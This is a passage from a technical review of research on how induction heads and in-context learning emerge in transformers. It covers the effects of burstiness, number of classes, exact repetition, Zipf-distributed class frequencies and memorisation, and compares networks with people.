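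When the training data had more classes, the network took longer to learn the matching subcircuit but not the copying one. Adding more labels made copying take much longer to learn and did not affect matching. Either change delayed the phase change of the whole network. A likely reason is that the network has to distinguish more items to match them and more labels to copy them.

Adding classes therefore makes both memorising and forming the circuit harder. In the experiments with fixed labels, more classes led to more in-context learning, apparently because they slowed memorising more than they slowed the circuit's formation. Singh and colleagues removed memorising as an option, so their experiments showed only the added difficulty of forming the circuit. They also suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not train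 language models to check.

Extra heads made the circuit form sooner. In a network with eight heads in the second layer, all eight became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the network reached about 98% with that head alone. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one head in the second layer throughout training, the network still learned the task, but its phase change came later.

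### The effect of context length

Reddy chose the three numbers by hand, but Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent alone leads to a similarly small description. Their network has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. It merges each head's query and key weights into one matrix, has no value weights, and keeps each attention layer's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream.

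If items and labels are vectors of *D* numbers, this network has 28*D*² weights, or 114,688 for *D* = 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever *D* is. They call the 19 corresponding numbers pseudo-parameters.

The proof uses a symmetry of the data. The items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating them all together leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient therefore has no preferred direction either, and can only strengthen or weaken a few general operations, such as comparing one item with another or a position with its neighbour. As a result, weights that start at zero never store information about a particular item.

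In experiments, only three of the 19 pseudo-parameters became large, again $\alpha$ for attention to the previous token, $\beta$ for matching and $\gamma$ for output. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner, so the other 16 are not needed for it to form.

They then derived how long each one takes to pass the value ½ when the context contains *N* item-label pairs:

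$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N),\qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2),\qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2),$$

always in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the time grows in proportion to the expression in brackets once *N* is large.

The untrained second layer returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up about 1/*N* of that average, so the gradient for $\gamma$ is proportional to 1/*N*. The gradient for $\beta$ is weaker, proportional to 1/*N*², because the untrained first layer also returns an average in which the right item is only a small part, and the two dilutions multiply. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have grown, $\alpha$ has a strong gradient and grows quickly. For large *N*, doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form.

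Muşat and colleagues confirmed the quadratic growth in simulations of their model, but experiments on other tasks have given conflicting results on whether longer contexts delay the circuit's formation. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness may help by shortening the effective context, but they did not test this. Besides zero starting weights, their derivation of these times assumes that only the three pseudo-parameters can change, that training follows the average gradient over all possible sequences in infinitely small steps, and that all the vectors are perpendicular to one another. Earlier proofs, including some for Markov chains, assumed that the network's layers were trained in separate stages, so training all three pseudo-parameters together is more realistic.

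### When memorised pairs come first

In this theory every item is new, so there is nothing to memorise, but text also contains fixed associations. *Birth of a Transformer*, a 2023 paper from Meta AI, modelled the mixture with bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive tokens. Some bigrams in the artificial sequences changed from one sequence to the next and others stayed the same, according to the technology news site Synced (2023). The transformer learned the fixed bigrams quickly and developed an induction head for the changing ones more slowly.

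Musat and colleagues' 2026 theory, which uses the example of Alan Turing and Alan Baker, calculates how much the fixed pairs hold back the induction head. A fraction $f_r$ of queries are tokens too rare to memorise, and in a fraction $f_v$ of the rest, a common token has an unusual partner. A fourth number, $\delta$, measures how strongly the network has memorised the usual partners, and it grows before $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

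Once $\delta$ is large, the network predicts the usual partners almost perfectly, and those queries no longer contribute to the induction head. Rare tokens have no stored partner, and their contribution is the same as before. For a common token with an unusual partner, memory favours the wrong answer, and copying is still useful. Musat and colleagues proved that the gradient for the induction head shrinks to

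$$g_{\text{after}} \approx \big[f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v\big]\; g_{\text{before}}.$$

Suppose that 10% of queries are rare, and 10% of the others have an unusual partner. Out of 1,000 queries, 100 are rare and 90 of the 900 common ones have an unusual partner. Only these 190 queries still contribute, so the gradient is 0.19 times its original size. If memorising is complete before the head starts to form, plain gradient descent needs about 1/0.19, or 5.3, times as many steps to build the same head. With no unusual partners, it needs ten times as many steps, or a hundred times as many if only 1% of queries are rare. If there are no rare queries or unusual partners, the gradient almost disappears and the head may never form.

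The reverse happened in many of the Omniglot runs, where copying came first and removed the reason to memorise. The theorem covers only the case in which memorising has already finished. It does not predict how long memorising takes when classes are numerous or varied, and Reddy's experiments changed that time.

Burstiness increases the gradient. Suppose the context contains *n* pairs, and the pair that answers the query appears *b* times. Each copy adds the same signal for the induction head, while the unrelated pairs, called distractors, cancel out on average. If distractors greatly outnumber the copies,

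$$g(b) = b\,g(1)\,\big[1+O(b/n)\big],$$

where the last term is a correction that becomes small when *b*/*n* is small. Three copies roughly triple the gradient. In the example with a factor of 0.19, they raise it to about 0.57 of what a single copy would give without memorising.

In Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences, three of the eight images belonged to the query's character, so *b*/*n* was 3/8 and the correction was too large to ignore. The theorem explains why burstiness should make the induction head form sooner in those experiments, but not how much sooner. It also defines burstiness as exact repetition of a pair, whereas the Omniglot contexts usually repeated a character with a different drawing.

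Musat and colleagues tested their account of the circuit on a two-layer network with 16 common and 64 rare tokens. Its relevant weights could change in 28 independent ways, but only $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ grew appreciably. When they kept only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the trained network, accuracy on rare tokens was 75%, compared with 77% for the whole network. If any one of these three was missing, accuracy was 5% or less.

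With only $\delta$ left, the network gave the usual partner of a common token 99% of the time, compared with 22% for the whole network. The whole network had stored almost all the pairs but rarely used them, probably because the induction head copied something from the context even when the right partner was absent. A network can therefore score low on an in-weights test even if it has memorised the pairs.

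The theorems assume that token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, that query and key weights are merged into one matrix, that value weights stay fixed, and that common pairs are all equally frequent. The result about memorised pairs also assumes that the query's usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the context. Musat and colleagues proved that weights with the simple structure keep it during training. They did not prove that randomly initialised weights move towards that structure, although the ones they trained did. Language models are normally trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight, so a gradient one-fifth as large does not necessarily make training take five times as long.

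### Skipping the memorising phase

In all these tasks, the answer is somewhere in the context or in the weights. In few-shot learning, the model often also has to work out what the task is. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals and then names a new country, the model has to infer that it should give the capital, and then recall it.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built a small version of this problem, which they call in-context meta-learning. Three tasks each label the same 64 classes differently. Each sequence contains four items with their labels under one task, followed by a query that is usually not among them. To label the query, the network has to infer the task from the four examples and recall the query's label under that task.

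A two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer learned this in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | Main attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | In both layers, the query attends to itself and the network ignores the context |
| 2 | About 75% | In the first layer, the query attends to the labels in the context but not to their items |
| 3 | 100% | The first layer joins each item to its label, and in the second layer the query attends to the labels |

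In phase 1, the network recalls the query's three possible labels but cannot tell which task applies, so it is right about a third of the time. In phase 2, it can rule some labels out. Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler case with two tasks, in which every class has its own label. The query then has two candidate labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the context, the other must be correct. With four examples and *K* classes, the chance of this is 4/(*K* − 1), which gives an accuracy of

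$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

The calculated value is 79% for eight classes but only 56% for 32, and trained networks restricted to the phase 2 attention patterns matched these values closely. The calculation also explains why the number of classes affected which phases the networks went through in the three-task experiments. With 128 or 256 classes, the networks went directly from phase 1 to phase 3 because the labels rule out so little. With 32 classes, they tended to start with phase 2.

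Burstiness affected the memorising phase. Minegishi and colleagues included the query's class in the context in a quarter of the sequences and varied how many times it appeared. As the number of copies increased, networks tended to skip phase 1. When the researchers kept one copy and raised the share of sequences that contained it, accuracy improved more smoothly and the phases became harder to distinguish. Large variation within classes also removed the early phases, as expected if those phases depend on memorising each item's label.

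The final circuit is not strictly an induction head, because the network does not simply copy a label. But its first layer does the same job as a previous-token head. Data that favour copying may also help a network infer tasks, since both abilities need this first step. Minegishi and colleagues found a similar order in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model. When it classified film reviews from two examples, attention from labels to their reviews peaked in early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was higher in middle and late layers.

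With two or more heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly and the three phases were no longer visible. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, and one head specialised in recall from the weights while another used the full context. A smooth loss curve in a large language model therefore does not rule out sudden changes in its circuits.

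## Exact repetition within a sequence and across the training set

In bursty Omniglot sequences, the network usually has to match different drawings of the same character. Repeated words in text are normally identical, and whole phrases often recur word for word, which makes repetition much easier to recognize.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of repetition separately. In-context repetition means the relevant item occurs several times within a sequence, while cross-sample repetition means the same item occurs in many training sequences, as a famous person's name does. Both shorten the plateau before a network learns where to attend, but in different ways.

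### One relevant token among many

Zucchet and colleagues designed a task that they could largely solve on paper, called single-location regression. Each input consists of *T* random vectors of *d* numbers, and the correct output depends only on the last one:

$$y^* = W^* x_T.$$

The matrix $W^*$ stays the same throughout training. The network has to learn both which position matters and what to do with the vector there. In the simplified network of the theory, each position *t* has one adjustable attention score $a_t$, and a matrix *W* transforms the weighted average:

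$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t.$$

Training starts with equal scores and with *W* at zero. From there, two numbers are enough to describe what the network has learned. One is *w*, which measures how far *W* has moved towards $W^*$. The other is $\Delta$, the amount by which the relevant position's score exceeds the others. If the relevant vector appears *B* times, always at the same positions, the two numbers at first change at the rates

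$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda\,(1+\Delta),\qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \lambda\, w,\qquad \lambda = \frac{B}{\sqrt{d}\,T}.$$

At the start, $\Delta$ cannot grow because *w* is zero, and attending to the right vector does not lower the loss until the network makes use of it. Meanwhile *w* grows slowly, because the relevant vector makes up only *B*/*T* of the average. Once *w* is above zero, $\Delta$ begins to grow, and each then speeds up the other. In the theories of the induction head, the output weights also grow before the attention weights.

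The loss falls by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its initial value after a time of about

$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2B}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T}{B}\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, the plateau grows in proportion to the sequence length and to the square root of the dimension. Simulations of the simplified network agreed closely:

$$t_{\text{plateau}} = 1.51\; T^{0.99}\, B^{-0.99}\, d^{\,0.49}.$$

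Doubling the length or quadrupling the dimension therefore doubles the plateau. The derivation assumes that training follows the average gradient in infinitely small steps, that *T* and *d* are large, and that *B* is small compared with *T*.

### How copies within a sequence help

Length and repetition enter the formula only as *T*/*B*, so four copies in a sequence of 512 vectors shorten the plateau as much as cutting the sequence to 128. With four copies, uniform attention gives the relevant content four times as much weight, so the gradients for *W* and the attention scores are larger from the beginning. The attention pattern is also less sparse, which makes it easier to find.

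The simplified network depends on the copies because it learns to attend to their fixed positions, so Zucchet and colleagues tested it with the same number of copies as in training.

### How repetition across sequences helps

To model cross-sample repetition, they replaced the relevant vector with one special vector in a fraction *p* of the sequences. This leaves the initial attention to the relevant position unchanged, but *W* learns one direction faster than the rest. The input's average squared size is $p + (1-p)/d$ along the special vector and only $(1-p)/d$ along every other direction. With 64 dimensions and *p* = 0.1, the first value is about eight times the second.

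The network soon learns what to do with the special vector, and from then on it has a reason to attend to the relevant position. The added attention speeds up learning in all the other directions. The plateau length is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

The formula gives these plateau lengths, relative to training without repetition:

| Share of sequences with the special vector | 64 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
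|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The benefit is larger in high dimensions, where learning *W* takes longer. In simulations, the plateau was shorter even on test sequences without the special vector, so the network had learned more than a response to one input.

The advantage is temporary because the network still has to learn the other directions after the plateau, and it has fewer examples of them. With enough training, varied data give a lower loss. In ordinary linear regression, where there is no attention to learn, this kind of imbalance only slows training.

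Repetition across the training set also helped in arithmetic. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct examples. On three tasks, models that saw fewer examples many times did much better than models that saw each example once or a few times. On one problem that normally needed 8 or 12 layers, some 4-layer models succeeded, including three that had seen 50 million examples ten times each. Language models likewise learn facts faster when biographies are repeated.

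### From the simplified network to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, using the Adam optimiser. The relevant vector now appeared at random positions, with an extra number to mark it. The loss again had a plateau and a sudden drop, and the plateau length followed

$$t_{\text{plateau}} = 0.76\; d^{\,1.29}\, T^{0.80}\, B^{-0.80}.$$

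Four copies shortened the plateau to about a third of its original duration. The exponents differ from those the theory predicts, partly because of the optimiser. In a one-layer transformer, the exponent for length was 0.57 with Adam and 1.07 with stochastic gradient descent. On the hardest versions, stochastic gradient descent took almost a hundred times as long as Adam. Cross-sample repetition also made the transformer learn sooner, especially in high dimensions, but the effect did not follow a simple power law.

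Experiments on language models support the idea that attention is the slow part to learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They found the checkpoint at which a model first solved a task, such as continuing a repeated string of tokens, and inserted its attention patterns into the previous checkpoint. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, even though the rest of the model came from the earlier checkpoint.

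Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known attention patterns. In one, the network had to attend to a few neighbouring cells in the previous state of a grid. Longer states made the plateau longer, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length.

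But sparser patterns were not always harder to learn. In another task, each output depended on a fixed subset of 16 input bits, and subsets of about half the bits were the hardest to learn. This is probably because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 bits but only 16 ways to choose one. The theory of Zucchet and colleagues covers the case where a single item matters, as it does for an induction head.

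### Repetition and the induction head

To test the theory on in-context learning, Zucchet and colleagues used associative recall. The network reads pairs of tokens and then a query, for example

YI AX UR ZY CA Z

and has to answer Y, the partner of Z. The pairs change with every sequence, so the network cannot memorise them, and transformers usually solve the task with an induction head. Without repetition, the time to reach 5% accuracy was

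$$t_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{\,0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{\,2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the number of pairs made the head take nearly five times as long to form. This is close to the quadratic growth that Muşat and colleagues derived for a simpler network. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because two sparse attention patterns, one in each of two layers, have to develop together.

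With in-context repetition, the query's pair appeared several times in the context. With cross-sample repetition, two chosen tokens were the query more often than others. Only the query token recurred, since its partner still changed from sequence to sequence. On test sequences without repetition, in-context repetition made the ability appear up to four times as early, and cross-sample repetition up to twice as early. The larger effect of in-context repetition fits the strong dependence on the number of pairs.

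Too much repetition made the networks generalise worse. If the query's pair is the only one that appears more than once, a network can answer with the most frequent partner without looking at the query. This works on most of the training data but fails when every pair appears only once. In the Omniglot sequences, a second character also repeats, which prevents this shortcut.

With heavy repetition, accuracy on the test sequences sometimes began to rise late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the few training sequences in which the query's pair appeared only once. Under their sampling method, if the pair appears eight times on average among 32 pairs, only about one sequence in a thousand contains it exactly once.

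In these tasks, the network could not store the answers, so it had to learn a general rule or copy from the context. Omniglot characters have fixed labels, so showing a character in more sequences also makes its label easier to memorise. This explains why cross-sample repetition can make an induction head form faster in associative recall, while in the Omniglot experiments in-context learning was stronger when each character was rarer.

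### Exact copies compared with new drawings

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, returned to Omniglot to compare exact copies with burstiness. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 characters, with the query's character present in the context in 90% of sequences. They varied how often it appeared and whether it appeared as a new drawing or as a copy of the query image:

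| Query's character in the context | In-context learning on new characters |
|---|---|
| Three other drawings | Appears, but is less stable and declines more |
| Three copies of the query image | Stronger and more stable |
| One copy of the query image | Appears |

One copy was therefore enough, and the copies did not reduce in-weights learning. When the context contained only other drawings, in-context learning was better with three than with one.

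They also compared the effect of exact copies with that of a long-tailed distribution, in which a few characters are common and most are rare. With about 3,600 training images in each case, a long-tailed set of 463 characters led to more in-context learning than a balanced set of 200, and the balanced set with exact copies led to the most. The long-tailed set had more than twice as many characters as the balanced set, so comparing those two does not isolate the effect of unequal frequencies.

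In the explanation Bratulić and colleagues propose, the previous-token head and matching depend on each other. If the context contains the query image itself, matching becomes very easy, so the previous-token head can develop sooner. In clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues, providing a finished part of the circuit similarly helped the rest form.

Results from a smaller network, with three layers and one head per layer, agree with this account. With exact copies, attention from each label to the image before it (the previous-token pattern) rose early in training, and attention from the query to the correct label rose later. With new drawings only, the previous-token pattern did not form, and images mostly attended to other images. In-context learning later declined even with copies, so exact copies reduce transience but do not always prevent it.

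### Does this contradict the burstiness finding?

*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, presents the single-copy result as evidence against earlier beliefs about burstiness. The result refines the earlier finding more than it contradicts it. Chan and colleagues showed that in-context learning needs sequences whose context can answer the query, and a single copy meets this condition. The new finding is that the number of appearances matters less when the match is exact.

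Chan and colleagues found that their networks learned less from the context when all images of a character were identical. This result seems harder to reconcile with the benefit of copies, but the character looked the same in every training sequence, which also made its label easy to memorise. Bratulić and colleagues copied an image only within a sequence and used different drawings in different sequences. This made matching easier, while memorising still required the network to recognise many drawings.

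How easily the transformer could memorise labels also mattered in their other experiments. With 200 characters and no copies, in-context learning did not appear, but it did when they gave the query a wrong label in 20% of sequences and, in bursty sequences, changed the label in the context to match. Memorised labels were then wrong, but copying the label from the context still worked. When they used a pretrained image-processing network, the transformer memorised the labels quickly and did not learn from the context.

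### Photographs, brain recordings and text

Burstiness alone did not produce in-context learning on three harder image collections (the photographs of CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, and the textures of DTD), but adding exact copies did. The same was true for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50, 100 or 950 training classes. With only 15 classes, Bratulić and colleagues got the best results by combining copies with changed labels. For some collections, they randomly cropped or rotated the images, so the copies were not always pixel-for-pixel identical.

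They also used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The network had to identify which movement a person was imagining. It trained on four collections of recordings and was tested on a fifth, with the examples and the query coming from different people. The network could not rely on exact copies in this test. Chance was 33%, and the accuracies are averages over three runs:

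| Training sequences | BNCI | High Gamma | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 33.5% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| Bursty, some labels changed | 35.2% | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| Bursty, some labels changed, exact copies | 37.6% | 39.7% | 47.7% |

The copies raised accuracy on all three test collections, but on two of them it stayed within seven percentage points of chance. No condition combined copies with unchanged labels, so the table does not show the effect of copies alone.

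Ordinary text contains many exact repetitions. Bratulić and colleagues counted repeated phrases in 50 million tokens each from Wikipedia and two collections of web pages, and found that even 20-token phrases recurred within a window of 2,048 tokens. In one Wikipedia list of mythical figures, for example, entry after entry states that someone fought the Lapiths at Pirithous' wedding. These counts make exact repetition a plausible cause of in-context learning in language models, but they do not measure its effect. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides more direct evidence, finding that highly repetitive text, mostly from LaTeX and XML files, speeds up the formation of induction heads.

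Added repetition can also help models without standard attention. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained language models that compress the context into a fixed-size summary and, during the last fifth of training, copied some sentences to later places in the same context. Accuracy at extracting information from documents rose by an average of 10.9 percentage points across four designs, while prediction of ordinary text became slightly worse.

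### Related examples without contrast

In practical uses of in-context learning, the examples are rarely exact copies of the query. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) varied how closely the examples resembled the query when fine-tuning (further training) four open language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The task was mainly translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. Each training sequence contained up to five translated sentences and a new sentence to translate.

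Models trained with randomly chosen examples in their context learned to translate using knowledge stored in their weights, but gradually lost the ability to use the context. A very similar example barely improved their translations, and when given one, they did worse than models trained without any examples.

When every context contained the most similar sentences available, the models did use related examples, but they were generally weaker when no related example was present, and they copied more. In one test, a model asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil instead gave the translation of another sentence in the context, about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The two English sentences had little in common besides the word "Iraq".

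Training without contrast encourages this mistake. If every example resembles the query, many of their translations contain useful words, and copying from almost any of them lowers the loss. Training then does little to teach the model to identify the matching example, or to translate without relying on examples. When a context mixes related and unrelated examples, copying from the wrong one raises the loss. A context with no related examples makes the model rely on its weights.

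To measure copying, Malu and colleagues included a paraphrase of the query in the context and then shuffled the translations among the examples. A model that matches sentences should use the translation attached to the paraphrase, even though it is now wrong. Models trained only on similar examples were more likely to reproduce one of the other translations. No model had seen shuffled contexts in training, so the test shows a tendency rather than how often models copy in normal use.

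To fix this, they varied the contexts. Half contained random examples, a quarter contained the examples most similar to the query, and a quarter contained one similar example among random ones. In a tenth of the random and similar contexts, they also replaced one example with a paraphrase of the query and its correct translation. Models trained this way did well with or without related examples, and similar training also worked for turning questions into database queries.

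The paraphrases mattered most when the test context contained a very close match, but adding a paraphrase to every training context made models much worse when no related example was available. A simple mixture of random and similar contexts, without paraphrases, did as well as the full method except when the test context had a very close match. Without paraphrases, the full method and the mixture worked equally well. The evidence for contrast between training sequences is therefore stronger than the evidence for contrast within a single context. Malu and colleagues point out that even the most similar sentences in a limited collection differ in how close they are to the query, so the simple mixture may already provide some contrast within each context.

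## Skewed class frequencies and the coexistence of both kinds of learning

Large language models are good at both in-context and in-weights learning, unlike the Omniglot networks trained on equally common characters. Chan and colleagues suspected that unequal word frequencies explain the difference. A network could memorise the common words but would still benefit from using the context for the many rare ones.

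### The Zipf distribution

In a large text, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, where the most common word has rank 1. For *N* classes, the Zipf distribution gives the class of rank *k* the probability

$$p(k) = \frac{k^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j^{-\alpha}}.$$

The Zipf exponent $\alpha$ sets the skew. At 0, all classes are equally common. At 1, which is about right for words, the second class is half as common as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as common. At 2, the second is a quarter as common and the tenth a hundredth. With 12,800 classes, the formula gives these shares of the data:

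| Zipf exponent | Most common class | 10 most common | 100 most common | Other 12,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | 52% | 48% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

At exponent 1, the ten most common classes make up more than a quarter of the data, but almost half comes from classes outside the top 100. At exponent 2, those rarer classes make up almost none of the data. The 6,400th most common class appears about once in 64,000 draws at exponent 1 and about once in 67 million at exponent 2.

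### Common and rare characters

Chan and colleagues trained transformers on the enlarged set of 12,800 characters, kept 90% of sequences bursty, and varied only the Zipf exponent. They tested in-weights learning separately on the ten most common characters and on the others.

At exponent 0, the networks learned from the context and memorised nothing. As the exponent rose, in-context learning fell and in-weights learning of the ten common characters improved. Near exponent 1, both were high. At exponent 3, even in-weights learning of the ten common characters got worse, because the top three made up 97% of the data and the other seven seldom appeared.

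Accuracy on the remaining characters stayed at chance for every exponent. The networks that showed both kinds of learning had therefore memorised only a few characters and had to rely on context for the rest.

Chan and colleagues called the match with the exponent of natural language a coincidence and warned that the best exponent may depend on the training regime. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning. Its 12-layer transformer, trained on Omniglot with exponent 1 and 90% bursty sequences, reached 84% on the in-context test and 65% on the in-weights test. In-context accuracy was at chance with four layers, and also with 12 layers and a larger image-processing network, which probably made the characters easier to memorise. An exponent of 1 is also not enough to explain induction heads in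 language models, because their formation depends more on word pairs than on the frequencies of single words.

### Why the rare classes matter

Reddy found the same optimum in the two-layer network that classified random vectors. Every context contained an example of the query's class, so the network could have solved the whole task by copying alone.

Reddy again attributes the result to the different speeds at which copying and memorising develop. At exponent 1, the common classes recur often enough for the network to memorise them early. The rare classes still account for much of the loss, and copying is the quickest way to reduce the loss on all of them. Once the induction head has formed, the loss is near zero on every class, and the network stops memorising with only the common classes stored. Above exponent 1, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss for an induction head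 to form. Below 1, the outcome depends on the number of classes, as it does with equal frequencies.

This network did not memorise the rarer classes either. That is hard to see from the in-weights score, because the test queries followed the same skewed class frequencies as the training data. With 1,024 classes and an exponent of 1, a network that had memorised only the 100 most common classes would still score about 70%.

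### Do rare items stay out of the weights?

The Omniglot transformer of Chan and colleagues probably had enough capacity to store the rare characters in its weights, though it did not. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits, with sequence frequencies following a Zipf distribution with exponent 1. Because the bits were random, a network could predict them only by memorising. The 12-layer transformers stored about one bit per parameter. At that rate, the Omniglot transformer could hold roughly 830,000 bits, while the labels of 12,800 characters amount to about 175,000. The comparison is rough, since recognising varied drawings also takes capacity, but it suggests that the rare characters were not memorised because memorising them was unnecessary or because they appeared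 too seldom in training.

The networks of Nguyen and colleagues memorised sequences roughly in order of rank, and rarer sequences needed fewer presentations. In the 12-layer transformers, the number of presentations before a sequence of rank *k* was memorised followed

$$n_k \propto k^{-0.7}.$$

The 1,000th most common sequence appears a thousandth as often as the most common one, but the network memorises it after only about 1/126 as many presentations. Memorising it therefore takes about eight times as long, rather than a thousand times. This pattern holds up to a certain frequency rank, which is higher in larger networks.

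To check that practice at memorising was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. They call this effect meta-memorization and attribute it partly to attention heads that learn to pass on information identifying any sequence, while the MLPs store particular sequences. When they put the earlier MLPs back into a retrained network, it recalled some of the old sequences.

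The context in these sequences contained nothing to copy, so the experiment does not measure how memorising competes with in-context learning. But if common items prepare a network to memorise rare ones, larger networks and longer training may leave fewer of the unfamiliar items that favour in-context learning.

### Transformers and people on the same task

Results averaged over several networks can look like coexistence even if each network has learned only one strategy. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) examined individual learners, including people, in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*.

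Each trial showed a query image in the middle of a ring of seven images and seven numbers. One image in the ring was a copy of the query, and the answer was the number three steps clockwise from it. Participants could discover this rule, which counts as in-context learning, or memorise the number that went with each image. At exponent 0, each of the 150 training trials had a new query image. The most common query image appeared 25 times at exponent 1 and 139 times at exponent 4.

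With 30 people per exponent, accuracy on new images was 86% at exponent 0 and 17% at exponent 4. When participants had to remember the number because the ring gave no help, accuracy was 7% at exponent 0 and 97% at exponent 4. Guessing gives 10%. Performance at the end of training was about the same in all groups, so only the later tests showed which strategy people had learned. A preregistered replication with 120 new participants confirmed the main results.

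Like people, two-layer transformers with one head per layer switched strategy around an exponent of 1. Across all exponents, 27% of these transformers learned only the rule and 67% only memorised. The remaining 7% memorised some images and, for the rest, picked a label from the context at random. Networks with up to ten layers also learned one strategy or the other. About 4% of people did well on both tests.

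Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that the apparent optimum at exponent 1 is a mixture of specialists. That may be true of their ring task, but it cannot explain the Omniglot figures from Chen and colleagues. If every network either copied perfectly or memorised perfectly, an average of 84% on the in-context test, where guessing gives 50%, would require about two thirds of the networks to be copiers. The average on the in-weights test could then be only about a third, but it was 65%. One difference between the tasks is that a tenth of the Omniglot sequences were not bursty, so memorising common characters still lowered the loss after a network had learned to copy. In the ring task, the context always contained the answer.

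A different distribution did produce individuals with both strategies. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield drew half the queries evenly from all images and half from a distribution with exponent 2, so the data combined a few very frequent images with many that rarely recurred. With this mixture, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied images before the repetitive ones applied the rule better than people who saw them in the opposite order, and both groups remembered images equally well. Transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training, then lost it as they learned the other.

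In a further experiment, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield blurred the display and let participants uncover parts of it with a mouse. People trained on varied images usually found the copy of the query first and then moved to its number. The transformers used an induction circuit, which performs similar steps but links all the items to their labels at once. This similarity is not evidence that brains contain induction heads.

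### Learning facts from repeated biographies

In these classification tasks, the context either gives the right label or gives none. Text also contains mistakes, so a language model may have to choose between what it learned in training and the information in its context. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each person had a date and city of birth, a university and a subject of study.

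They gave the model three tests. In the first, the model had no context and had to complete a sentence about a person from training. In the second, the context contained biographies of three new people, and the model had to find the right fact about one of them. The third test used a person from training but changed the facts in the context, to see whether the model answered from its training data or from the context.

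If each document had only one paragraph per person, the model learned to recall facts but not to use the context. In the other version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order, so the model could predict the second paragraph about a person from the first. It learned to use the context first and to recall facts later in training. With 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000, it still learned to use the context but did not develop reliable recall, which agrees with the effect of many rare classes in Omniglot.

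This model's weakness was that it followed the context when the context contradicted its memory, even for facts it could recall almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the facts in the first paragraph about a person with random alternatives. With as little as 1% replaced, the model still followed the context early on but relied more on its memory as recall improved.

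Because of the errors, the model gradually lost the ability to use facts about new people. Its attention moved from the answer in the context to the person's name, as if it were recalling someone seen in training. Kim and colleagues suggest that the copying circuit received less and less training signal once recall was reliable, and that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, then weakened it.

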